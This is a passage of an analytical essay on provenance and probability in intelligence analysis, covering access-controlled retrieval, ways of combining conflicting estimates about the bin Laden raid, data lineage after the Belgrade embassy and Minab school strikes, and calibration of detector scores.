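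The number of users cleared to read a model's output falls quickly as the model draws on more compartments. If half the users held each clearance, and the clearances were unrelated, one user in eight could read the output of a model that drew on three compartments, and about one in 1,000 could if it drew on ten. Real clearances overlap, so the number would fall less steeply.

Staff may mark a particular output differently if established classification guidance supports it. But the easiest way for an official in a hurry to make the answer safe to share could be to remove its sources. The reader would then get "33%, according to multiple sensitive sources", and couldn't see why it conflicts with the driver's report.

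### Searching only what the reader may see

Permission-aware retrieval is a more promising remedy. The agency keeps classified reports out of the model's training and stores them in a database, each with its own markings. When a reader asks a question, software checks their clearances, searches only the reports they may open, and gives those to the model to summarise and cite. If the model keeps nothing from earlier questions, the agency has a good argument that the answer needs only the markings of the reports behind it. ODNI requires AI systems to carry forward handling rules where feasible and to keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable, though it does not prescribe this technique.

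The reader cleared for AMBER would now get an answer, but it would put the chance of firing at 75%, because the driver's report alone makes the odds 3 to 1. A colleague with all three clearances would get 33%. Both answers would cite their sources correctly, and neither official would know why they disagreed. In a crisis, the official with less information would be more alarmed, though with different reports it could be the official with more.

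The software could show the reader that other relevant reports exist and whom to ask about them. ODNI's directive supports a "responsibility to provide" information, but it still exempts reports so sensitive that agencies may hide their existence. A traitor could infer from even a bare notice that someone in the brigade was talking. It might be safer to alert the officer who controls the hidden report that a colleague is working without it, and let that officer decide whether to share it.

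A system like this would have kept the September 2002 report from Jones, because he was not on the list. But if it recorded who opened the report, it could have alerted the dossier's drafters that none of his specialists had read it. It could also have counted the Curveball reports and shown that nearly all of them came from one man. It could not have found the German representative's warning unless someone had written it down and filed it where the software could search.

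Readers also depend on agencies' willingness to share. In *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, Banco and Landay (2026) reported for Reuters that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, though one official said it had started co-writing some again in recent months. Five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. The story relies heavily on anonymous officials, and the agencies dispute it. The CIA said it "participates fully", and an ODNI official said the number of assessments was close to its historical level.

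Nobody in the story blames software, and better software would not have helped much, because it cannot retrieve a joint assessment that nobody has written. Two former officials said that the FBI stopped sharing some intelligence with the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks in late 2025, after a dispute over who could investigate the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk. A retrieval system at the center could have kept answering questions during those weeks without any sign in its answers that FBI reports were missing.

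## The bin Laden raid and conflicting probabilities

In the spring of 2011, President Barack Obama's advisers gave him figures from about 40% to 95% for the chance that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had read much the same reports, whereas officials had disagreed about Iraq in 2002 partly because they had read different ones. Obama found the figures confusing, but he ordered a raid on 29 April, and two days later American commandos found bin Laden there and killed him.

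The evidence was circumstantial. Michael Morell, then the CIA's deputy director, describes it in CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*. By August 2010 the agency had followed a man it believed was bin Laden's courier to the compound. The walls were 12 to 18 feet high, there was no telephone or internet connection, and the residents burned their rubbish. The CIA later learned that a third family lived there and never went out, and that the family's size and the children's ages matched bin Laden's family. It also learned that the courier still worked for al-Qaeda, which made it much less likely that he was hiding a drug dealer.

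Accounts differ even on the first judgement. Morell remembers analysts telling Obama late in 2010 that there was a "high probability" that the courier was sheltering bin Laden. Graham Allison's *How It Went Down*, in Time, puts their confidence that December at 60%. On the scale American analysts use today, 60% is "likely", one step below "highly probable".

### Who gave which figure

Most of the figures come from four accounts. The journalist Mark Bowden described a meeting with Obama in a 2012 book, which *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) uses in its study of the episode. Michael Vickers, the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, spoke to the makers of the film *Zero Dark Thirty* in July 2011, and a lawsuit later forced the release of the *Transcript from Background Interview with Mark Boal and Kathryn Bigelow* (2011). Bob Woodward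 reported some figures in the Washington Post within a week of the raid, and Emptywheel's *Obama Took Big Risk in Deciding to Go After Bin Laden* (2011) quotes them. William McRaven, the admiral who commanded the raid, gave his account ten years after it in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*.

| Estimate | Who gave it | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | The CIA officer leading the pursuit | Bowden |
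| About 80% | Most people at the meeting | Bowden |
| About 80% | Vickers and some CIA counterterrorism staff | Vickers |
| 60–80% | Several assessments | Woodward |
| 60–70% | Most of a late review team | Vickers |
| 60% | Morell | Bowden and Vickers |
| 40–60% | The review team as a whole | McRaven |
| 40% | One member of the review team | Vickers |
| 40% | Michael Leiter, who organised the review | Woodward |
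| 30–40% | Unnamed people at the meeting | Bowden |

Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, may have been passing on his team's lowest figure, which would make the three accounts of the 40% roughly compatible. The highest figure is uncertain too. In a report carried by Kompas (2011), an Indonesian newspaper, a CIA analyst called John rates his confidence "as high as 80 percent". John may not be the team leader in Bowden's account, or he may have given different figures at different meetings.

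The dates also conflict. Friedman and Zeckhauser place Bowden's meeting in March and attribute its lowest figure to the review team, but Vickers says that team started work only about two weeks before the raid. Either other people gave the low figures in March, or later accounts have merged two meetings. Few documents exist that could settle the question. Nicholas Rasmussen, then on the National Security Council staff, told CTC Sentinel that the meetings had no written agendas, and both he and McRaven warned that they might misremember details.

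### What the review team was asked to do

A red team is a group that looks for weaknesses in a plan or a judgement. According to Vickers, Leiter volunteered one "to just reassess the intelligence" and look for other explanations, using analysts from several agencies, but McRaven recalls that Obama asked Leiter for the review. WHYY's *Obama’s decision-making on bin-Laden raid*, which draws on a book by the journalist Peter Bergen, describes the team's job as more partisan, with members giving every reason to think bin Laden was not there.

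The weight the team's estimate deserved depends on which version is right. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept the partisan one, and argue that Obama should have discounted a figure from people who had been told to be sceptical. But if the team was taking a fresh look, its independence from the CIA officers who had pursued bin Laden for years was a reason to listen to it. Vickers's figures suggest a fresh look, since people under orders to argue against the CIA would probably not have come out mostly at 60 to 70%. The team also had a specific reason for doubt, as it did not believe that bin Laden would risk having so many visitors, according to the Associated Press (2011).

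### How Obama responded

Obama wanted to know why people with the same information disagreed so much. According to Bowden, Morell answered that their past experience differed. Morell had been involved in the mistaken analysis of Iraqi weapons, and said the case for those weapons had been "much stronger" than the case that bin Laden was in the compound. Hot Air's *Obama planned to try Bin Laden in federal court if he surrendered* (2012) quotes an extract in which Morell added that he would not have gone above 60% even if a human source had told the CIA directly that bin Laden was there.

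That remark suggests that Morell's 60% partly reflected his confidence in the evidence. After Curveball he had good reason to distrust a human source, but a new witness who supports a claim should still raise its probability at least a little. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, also mixed probability with confidence by calling the figures percentages of confidence. Obama could not tell how much of the spread came from disagreement about where bin Laden was and how much from disagreement about the evidence.

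Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and called the matter "a flip of the coin". A week after the raid, he told CBS that it had been "a 55/45 situation", according to The Washington Times. His memoir again puts the odds at 50–50, according to *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad* (Ahmad, 2020). Robert Gates, then defence secretary, recalled it as a "50/50 crapshoot" in an oral history quoted in Perry's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*.

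Friedman and Zeckhauser treat the 50–50 as Obama's estimate of the chance that bin Laden was there, and conclude that he gave too much weight to the lowest figures. If he weighted the estimates of 95%, 80% and 60% equally, he would have had to give the 40% estimate about three-quarters of the total weight to reach 50%. They suggest he may have done this because people often lean towards caution when probabilities are unclear and fall back on 50–50 when a question seems complicated.

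It is also possible that Obama meant something broader than the chance that bin Laden was there. Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, called the raid a 51–49 decision, weighing the danger of a break with Pakistan as well as the chance of finding bin Laden. Obama's "50-50 call" in the memoir could include those risks. His remarks to CBS are harder to read that way, because he immediately added that nobody could say for certain that bin Laden was there.

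### The argument for one number

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a leader who has to act now should treat a range of probabilities as a single figure. They imagine two urns of marbles, one 40% red and the other 80% red. Someone who draws from an urn picked at random has a 60% chance of a red marble. If two urns are 80% red and one is 40% red, the chance is 67%. In the same way, a president should weight his advisers' estimates by how much he trusts them, because any other figure would contradict his own view of whom to trust. If he trusts two advisers equally, he should take the midpoint of their estimates. If he trusts the higher estimate twice as much, he should give it twice the weight.

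On this argument, giving Obama a range meant that he had to combine the estimates himself, in his head, though he knew the judgement of the people who made them less well than their colleagues did. The paper recommends instead that analysts agree on weights beforehand, perhaps with a "synthesizer" whose only job is to judge how credible each estimate is.

They would also have told him separately how far new evidence might move the estimate, which they call its responsiveness. A leader could use it to decide whether to wait, as in the example of the missile brigade and tomorrow's satellite pass. In Abbottabad there was little to gain by waiting. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told Obama that the agency was probably near the limit of what it could learn in the near term. McRaven thought that after mid-May the heat would ground his helicopters for about four months.

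Some readers will object that a single number looks too scientific. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that vague language also misleads people, and that analysts can state the uncertainty separately. Another objection is that analysts will exaggerate if they expect their estimates to be averaged. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that no procedure removes this temptation, and they suspect that the 95% estimate may itself have been an attempt to sway the president.

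### Three ways to combine four estimates

The rule that software uses to merge estimates can matter more than any one adviser's opinion. Three common rules give very different answers when combining estimates of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40%. Two of them use odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false.

| Estimate | Odds | Natural logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 ÷ 5 = 19 | 2.94 |
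| 80% | 80 ÷ 20 = 4 | 1.39 |
| 60% | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 40% | 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 | −0.41 |

The simple average is (95 + 80 + 60 + 40) ÷ 4, or about 69%, the figure Friedman and Zeckhauser give for equally credible advisers.

Adding the last column and dividing by four gives an average log-odds of 1.08. This converts to odds of 2.95 to 1, or a probability of about 75% (2.95 ÷ 3.95). The result is higher than the simple average because log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so a very confident adviser affects the average more. If the team leader had said 99.9% instead of 95%, the simple average would have risen by about one point, to 70%, but the log-odds average would have risen to 89%.

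The last rule treats each estimate as independent evidence. Suppose there was a 50% chance that bin Laden was present before anyone looked at the evidence, and each adviser then found something the others did not know. Their odds should then be multiplied, which gives 19 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.67 = 76, or a probability of 76 ÷ 77, about 99%. The 60% and 40% estimates cancel out, so the two most doubtful advisers together have no effect on the answer.

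Multiplying is sometimes correct. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who each start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One discovers secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, and the other discovers unannounced air exercises and raises it to 40%. An average of 35% would be too low, because neither analyst has allowed for the other's discovery. If the discoveries are unrelated, the first discovery multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 19 by about 8.1 and the second by about 12.7. The combined odds are about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%.

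Vickers said of the 80% and the 40% estimates for Abbottabad that "it's still the same evidence", and Morell told Obama much the same. Multiplying would have counted the courier, the walls and the hidden family four times, just as circular reporting counts one source more than once. If four advisers read the same file and each said 80%, multiplying would give 99.6%, although the file still justified only 80%. The overlap was probably incomplete, because some analysts give more weight to information they collected themselves, but it was far too large for 99% to be reasonable.

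### What an average leaves out

If Obama's four advisers had all said 69%, the average would have been the same, but he would have had little to ask them. Because he had their separate estimates, he could ask the team leader and Morell why theirs differed by 35 points, and learn that Iraq was part of the reason.

Questions like that can change the combined estimate of 69%. Some officials thought the team leader, who gave the 95% estimate, had become too attached to the theory. Leaving that estimate out lowers the average to 60%. Leaving out the review team's 40%, because the team was told to be sceptical, raises it to 78%. As with the vote on Iraq, the difference matters only to someone whose threshold lies between these figures, such as a president who needed a 65% chance before risking a clash with Pakistan. Obama ordered the raid while calling it a coin flip, so an estimate of 69% would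 probably not have changed his decision.

Wording that a group agrees on can hide disagreement as thoroughly as an average can. In March 1951 the CIA's estimates office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, took this to mean about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, as Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability*.

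Friedman and Zeckhauser are right that Obama needed a combined figure. In an interview, Friedman asked for a weighted average alongside a clear statement of confidence (WUSF, 2014). But their method requires analysts to settle questions of credibility before the president hears the result, and the analysts who settled such questions in 2002 were often wrong. It would be safer to give the president the combined figure first, with the individual estimates beside it.

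Software that fuses estimates would need to do the same. Along with the combined figure of 69%, it would have to show the range of estimates, from 40% to 95%, and the main reason for each, such as the number of visitors or the memory of Iraq. It would also have to show which evidence the estimates share, so that a reader could tell whether four estimates came from separate evidence or from the same file.

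Software can display only the reasons people give it, and some never came up in the meetings. In December 2009 an informant whom the CIA expected to lead it to bin Laden's deputy blew himself up at an American base in Khost, Afghanistan, killing seven CIA employees. According to Kompas, a senior intelligence official said that nobody mentioned the bombing in Panetta's meetings, although everyone there knew what it would mean to be wrong again.

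## The Belgrade embassy bombing and data lineage

On the night of 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States and its NATO allies were bombing Yugoslavia to force its troops out of Kosovo. The crew hit the building their orders specified, which they believed was a Yugoslav arms agency. Unlike Obama's advisers in 2011, who could argue about evidence they had all read, the officers who approved the Belgrade target could not argue about its location, because the material they had did not show how an analyst had found it.

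### How the wrong building became a target

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, and John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, explained the mistake to the House Intelligence Committee that July. *CIA Picked One NATO Target, Led To Embassy Hit* (Zakaria, 1999) reports that the intended target was the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, about 300 yards from the embassy. Tenet told the committee that the directorate was the only target the CIA had nominated in the 11-week campaign.

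Hamre's (1999) testimony, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, gives the fullest description of how the target passed review. He divided targeting into four stages: the president and his advisers set the rules, staff develop each target, senior officers approve it, and a crew carries out the attack. The second stage produces a target folder, which serves roughly the same purpose for a bombing as an intelligence assessment does for a policy decision.

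The first error came in that second stage. An analyst used what Hamre called an inappropriate technique to find the directorate on a map that the National Imagery and Mapping Agency had made for another purpose. Some targets, such as refineries and railway yards, are easy to locate because they look distinctive in photographs, he explained. An office building in a large city looks like its neighbours, so the method of finding it matters much more.

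Senior officers then asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, how it helped the Yugoslav war effort and how they could limit the damage around it. They did not normally ask how anyone knew where it was. Hamre thought they would have asked if the folder had described the analyst's method, which it did not. He had an interest in presenting the problem as one that a better form could fix, but his explanation is plausible. McGeorge Bundy asked in 1962 how the agency knew what it knew, and that would have been the right question here too.

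The last safeguard was a set of databases listing embassies, hospitals and other places that American forces must not hit. Staff compare a target's coordinates with the listed locations, so the check works only if those locations are right. Hamre admitted that the databases were not kept properly up to date. A few people in the government knew where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them.

Adding more databases would not necessarily have helped. Suppose that each of three databases leaves out one embassy in 20. If the omissions are unrelated, all three will miss a given embassy only once in 8,000 cases. If all three copy from the same list, they will miss it once in 20. An officer who gets three clear results cannot tell which figure applies without knowing where each database got its entries. If they share a source, the officer may be counting one gap in the data as three separate assurances,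 which is also a form of circular reporting.

Hamre stressed that the error was rare. American and allied forces had attacked more than 900 targets, and he knew of no other case in which staff had located a legitimate target in the wrong building. But investigators had not yet established the cause of 14 of the campaign's 30 cases of unintended damage, so he could not rule out others. He suggested describing in every target folder how the target had been located, with stricter standards for offices in cities than for refineries.

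The two witnesses disagreed about who was responsible. Tenet called the bombing an intelligence error, while Hamre insisted that the error was the Defense Department's, because the department drops the bombs. The Independent reported that the error happened because the Pentagon's mapmakers had failed to update their work. Hamre defended the mapmakers and blamed the way the analyst had used their map.

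### China's response

The day after the bombing, the American defence secretary and the CIA director called it an error in a joint statement, *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (Cohen and Tenet, 1999). Chinese leaders did not accept this. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing with stones and set fire to the consul's residence in Chengdu. China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights and arms control. In June an American envoy, Thomas Pickering, travelled to Beijing with a fuller explanation, which the Chinese government called unconvincing. By the end of the year, the United States had agreed to pay $4.5 million to the wounded and the families of the dead and $28 million for the embassy building, and China had agreed to pay about $2.9 million for damage to American missions.

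China's suspicion was understandable. The CIA had chosen only one target in the whole campaign, and American bombs had hit the embassy of a country that opposed the war. But the CIA's limited role is also consistent with an accident, because an agency that has never nominated a target for a campaign is more likely to make a mistake. British and Danish newspapers later alleged that the attack was deliberate, which American officials denied. Hamre testified that he had found no evidence of intentional wrongdoing.

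Beijing might have found a detailed record made before the attack more credible than an explanation written afterwards. But to share such a record, the United States would have had to reveal how it chooses targets, and Hamre would not describe target development in detail even to Congress in open session. China could also have dismissed the record as a forgery. Belgrade is evidence that missing provenance can cause a dangerous mistake between nuclear powers, but not that it leads to military escalation, because the crisis stayed diplomatic.

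### A standard way to record origins

If the analyst's software had automatically recorded the map and the method, the folder could have included both without anyone having to remember to add them. Data lineage aims to create such a record for every step in producing an output. The best-known general format for these records is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's technical standards body, published in 2013.

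PROV describes the history of a piece of information with three kinds of item. An entity is a thing, such as a photograph, a report or a judgement. An activity, such as translating a report or running a program, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. Standard relations connect them, including "used", "was generated by", "was derived from" and "acted on behalf of".

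Take the invented missile brigade again. This time fusion software has combined a CIA report and a report from an allied service, and has judged that there is an 80% chance that the brigade is preparing to fire. In simplified form, the record might look like this:

| Item | Type | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement: 80% chance of firing | Entity | Generated by Thursday's fusion run; derived from the CIA report and the allied report |
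| Thursday's fusion run | Activity | Used both reports; carried out by the fusion software |
| Fusion software, version 4 | Agent | Acted on behalf of the duty analyst |
| CIA report | Entity | Derived from the notes of Tuesday's conversation |
| Allied report | Entity | Derived from the notes of Tuesday's conversation |
| Notes of Tuesday's conversation | Entity | Attributed to source 17, the driver |

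Both reports come from the same conversation with the driver, as a reader can find by following the links back from the judgement. A reader who sees only the judgement would assume that two services agree.

Software can also follow the links forward. If the CIA decides that source 17 was lying, a search can start at the notes and list every judgement that depended on them. A withdrawal notice of the kind the agency planned after Iraq would not reach someone who had read only a summary of the report, but a forward search would find the summary as well.

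PROV can also record the information missing from the Belgrade folder. A record can link an activity to a "plan", the procedure the agent followed, such as a particular way of finding an address on a map. With such a record, an approving officer could have questioned the specific procedure. The record does not establish whether the procedure was sound or whether the driver told the truth.

### Counting the driver twice

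The 80% illustrates how circular reporting affects a probability. Suppose analysts initially put the chance that the brigade is preparing to fire at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each report is of launchers leaving the garrison, and analysts think such a report is four times as likely if the brigade is preparing to fire as if it is not. This multiplier of four is the report's likelihood ratio.

The first report multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, or a probability of 50%. If the second report is independent, it multiplies them by four again, to 4:1, or 80%. If it only repeats the driver's story, the probability should stay at 50%. Software that counted both the repeat and a third copy as new evidence would put it at 94%.

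Often nobody knows whether two reports share a source. Suppose a report like the driver's arrives 80% of the time when the brigade is preparing to fire and 20% of the time when it is not. Two independent reports both arrive 64% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second. Two reports that share a source always arrive together, so the figures stay at 80% and 20%. An analyst who thinks independence and a shared source equally likely should average 64% with 80%, and 4% with 20%. This gives 72% and 12%, a likelihood ratio of six. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by six gives 6 to 4, a probability of 60%, which is lower than the 65% midpoint between 50% and 80%.

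The result is below the midpoint because agreement between reports makes a common source more likely. In this example, two matching reports raise that chance from one-half to two-thirds. A principal who would raise the alert level at 70% should therefore wait, although the software's 80% would have justified acting. A telephone call to the allied service might be enough to establish where its report came from, and therefore whether the right figure is 50% or 80%.

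### Fusing estimates that may overlap

Engineers who build tracking systems face the same problem when radars pass data to one another. In a large network, it may be impossible to work out how strongly the sensors' errors are correlated.

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a cautious method for this situation, called covariance intersection. Ordinary fusion begins by giving each estimate a precision, which is one divided by the square of its typical error, and adds the precisions together. Adding them is correct only if the errors are unrelated. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead. If *A* and *B* are matrices describing the size and direction of the two estimates' errors, the matrix *C* for the combined estimate comes from

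*C*⁻¹ = *wA*⁻¹ + (1 − *w*)*B*⁻¹

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The software chooses the weight that gives the smallest overall error. It then averages the two positions, giving each one influence in proportion to its weighted precision.

If two sensors each have an error of 100 metres, covariance intersection leaves the combined error at 100 metres whatever the weight, because averaging two equal precisions gives the same precision. Ordinary fusion would reduce the error to 71 metres. Covariance intersection is more useful when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one locates a launcher to within 20 metres from east to west but only 100 metres from north to south, and the other does the reverse. Ordinary fusion gives an error of about 20 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection gives about 28 metres, which is still much smaller than the 100-metre error in each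 sensor's weaker direction, and this figure holds however strongly the sensors' errors are related.

That guarantee depends on each sensor reporting its error accurately. If two offices both place an arms agency in the embassy building and understate their uncertainty, the method will combine their reports into a confident estimate of the wrong location.

The same approach works for the driver. If the software gives each report a weight of one-half, it multiplies the odds by the square root of four twice, which is the same as multiplying them by four once. The result is 50%, which is correct if both reports come from one source. But the software would also reach 50% if the reports were independent and the correct answer was 80%. This cautious rule avoids counting one source twice, but it also gives up real corroboration, which could delay a warning of a real attack. It is therefore a sensible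 default when lineage is missing, but a poor substitute for lineage that an agency could have kept.

### Where the record breaks

Data lineage is often first lost during record matching, because software that merges two files may discard the details it does not use. A later user cannot undo a wrong match unless the software kept both original files, the match score and the rule it used. The Belgrade bombing involved a matching error of this kind made by hand, in which the analyst incorrectly linked a real organisation to a real building.

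Chained models lose more source links at each step. One model might find vehicles in a photograph, a second might classify their movement as unusual, and a third might write that the brigade is preparing to fire. If each model preserves the source links for 90% of the claims it handles, the final text will have complete links for about 73% of them. Someone may then file that text in a database, where another model finds it a month later and treats it as a new report. Analysts made a similar mistake when they layered judgements about Iraqi weapons.

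Data that agencies buy may have no usable record of where it came from. Brokers collect location data from phone apps, merge it with data from other brokers and resell it, sometimes under contracts that keep the original supplier secret. An agency that buys from two brokers may think it has two independent sightings of the brigade's commander when both came from the same weather app on his phone.

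Knowledge held in a model's weights is the hardest to trace. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers in response to each batch of text, and the finished model contains no record of which documents made a given sentence likely. Researchers can estimate which training documents influenced an answer, but the estimates are rough and take a lot of computation for large models.

Retrieval does not fully solve this. Software can accurately list the documents it gave the model before the model answered, but those documents did not necessarily determine the answer. A model might receive five recent reports on the brigade and still base its answer on a pattern from its training data, such as old news stories in which similar launchers left garrison before a test. An analyst who checked the five citations would find them real and relevant, and would have no sign that the model would have written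 the same thing without them.

PROV allows for this difference. A record that an activity used a document and produced a judgement does not imply that the judgement was derived from the document. Software that logs every retrieved document as a source of the answer treats use as derivation. Testing for derivation requires removing a document and running the analysis again, and even this can mislead when documents overlap. If the model correctly treats the two brigade reports as one source, removing just one leaves the answer unchanged, so both look unimportant even though the driver's story determined the answer.

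### What is public about Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to analyse drone video. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the system combines satellite images, radar and other data, and cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions. It also takes in material from language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which summarise documents.

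Albergotti describes what officers can do with Maven, but not what they can find out about a target's history. Public documentation for Foundry, another Palantir product, describes a tool that charts how each dataset depends on others, so the company clearly knows how to track data lineage. This is weak evidence about Maven, though. An officer needs to know the date of the image behind a target, whether anyone has questioned the target since, and which documents a model's summary left out. Maven could include a chart of datasets without giving an officer any of this information in the minutes before approval.

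### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that it killed 168 children and 14 adults. Some early commentators blamed AI.

Officials publicly explained the Belgrade bombing to Congress within 11 weeks. More than seven months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not released its report and planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The report had been almost finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Amnesty International USA notes that a White House spokesperson had confirmed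 in March that the department would release a full report. A Senate committee later voted to limit Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released it.

Most of what is known about the findings comes from leaks. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. People briefed on the inquiry told the newspaper that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. An American official and a person familiar with the targeting similarly told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error was probably the cause.

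Officials have said much less on the record. In May an American commander said the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026, for Reuters). But satellite images show that the school and a Revolutionary Guard base shared a compound in 2013, and that by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). President Donald Trump accepted in July that old intelligence might have been to blame, but doubted that there could be a conclusive report.

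If the leaks are right, the American government had the correct information but did not connect it to the target. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff later reviewed the site several times without updating its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth how analysts can formally report doubts about a target and what review must follow. To preserve data lineage, the analyst's note needed a link to the target's entry, so that anyone who opened the entry would see that someone had questioned it.

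In another leak, three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained warnings that the intelligence was years out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". On this account, commanders at Minab went ahead despite having at least part of the information they needed to question the target, which the officers who approved the Belgrade target lacked. Better data lineage would have fixed the problem at Belgrade but perhaps not the one at Minab. The New Arab adds that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began, so there may have been too many warnings for any single one to stand out.

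The military may also have been slow to learn from the strike. In July, Zachary Cohen of CNN reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows such an attack. His sources said only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned from interviews, although others were still planning strikes on Iran. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review, and that the failures went back years.

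None of these accounts establishes that AI caused the strike. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not show that the school was one of them. Albergotti thinks AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. That is possible, but a model searching only the official database would have found the same outdated entry the officers found.

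### What lineage costs

Storage is the weakest objection to keeping lineage, at least for written assessments. A judgement that rests on 20 reports, each with five processing steps, needs about 100 links. At 200 bytes a link, the record takes 20 kilobytes, less than a small photograph. Video needs far more space. A camera that records 30 frames a second, with ten detections in each, produces about 26 million detections a day. At 500 bytes each, the records would fill 13 gigabytes a day, and the compressed video might add another 50. An agency with thousands of cameras would have to delete some of this, and would do best to keep the data behind any judgement that someone acted on.

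Software can record most links in a fraction of a second, so the delay comes mainly from people reading them. Hamre worried in 1999 about slowing wartime operations. An officer who must approve hundreds of targets in a day cannot study a chart for each, so the display could show only the few facts most likely to change a decision, such as the date of the newest image, the number of independent sources and any unresolved objection. Someone has to choose those facts in advance, and in early 1999 few people would have thought to include how an address was found.

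Protecting sources is harder. The table for the missile brigade shows that source 17 spoke to the CIA on Tuesday and that an allied service had access to the same conversation. Although it does not name the driver, a security officer in the brigade could use the date to narrow the list of suspects. Even the traceability that American rules on AI call for, as far as practicable, could expose a source if every reader saw every link.

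One compromise is to let software examine the full record and show most readers only its conclusion, for example that two reports share an origin. In 2002 this could have warned readers about the Curveball reports without identifying him. The full record would still have to exist, and a spy who copied it would learn which agents had supplied which reports, and when. An agency could keep the links in separate compartments to limit the damage from a single theft, but software in one compartment might then be unable to detect that a report in another came from the same source.

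## A vehicle detector's score and an analyst's confidence

A leader who has a complete record of an output's origins still needs to know what the number attached to it means. Suppose vehicle-detection software draws a box around a vehicle in a satellite photo of the missile brigade's garrison and labels it "launcher 0.92". The wording changes three times before the figure reaches the president.

| Stage | Wording |
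|---|---|
| Detector's output | Launcher 0.92 |
| Image analyst's note | Launcher outside its shelter (0.92) |
| Written summary | The system is 92% confident that a launcher has left its shelter |
| Spoken briefing | We have 92% confidence that the brigade is preparing to fire |

A label on one patch of a photograph has become a judgement about what a foreign commander intends, through a series of small changes and without anyone lying. The machine score has also become a probability and then a statement of analytic confidence. The number stayed at 92 throughout, so nobody had an obvious reason to query it.

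### Where the 0.92 comes from

The detector is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune on labelled pictures. For each new picture it calculates one number, called a logit, for every category it knows. A higher logit means a better fit, but logits can be any size, including negative. A formula called softmax converts them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If *z* is the logit for "launcher", the launcher score is

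*e*ᶻ ÷ (the sum of *e* raised to each category's logit)

where *e* is about 2.718. With three categories, the calculation might look like this:

| Category | Logit | *e* to the power of the logit | Score | Score after dividing logits by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Fuel truck | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary lorry | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Only the differences between the logits affect the scores. If a blurred haystack had logits of 1.0, −2.0 and −2.3, each three lower than in the table, its launcher score would also be 0.92. The haystack barely resembles a launcher, but it resembles a fuel truck or a lorry even less. Some detectors reduce this problem by adding a category for "none of these" or by scoring each category separately.

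### Checking a score against results

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this to mean that, of all predictions with a score of *p*, a proportion *p* should be correct.

To test for this, developers run the detector on pictures whose contents they know, group the predictions by score, and compare each group's average score with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more. Here is an invented test on 1,000 pictures:

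| Score range | Pictures | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
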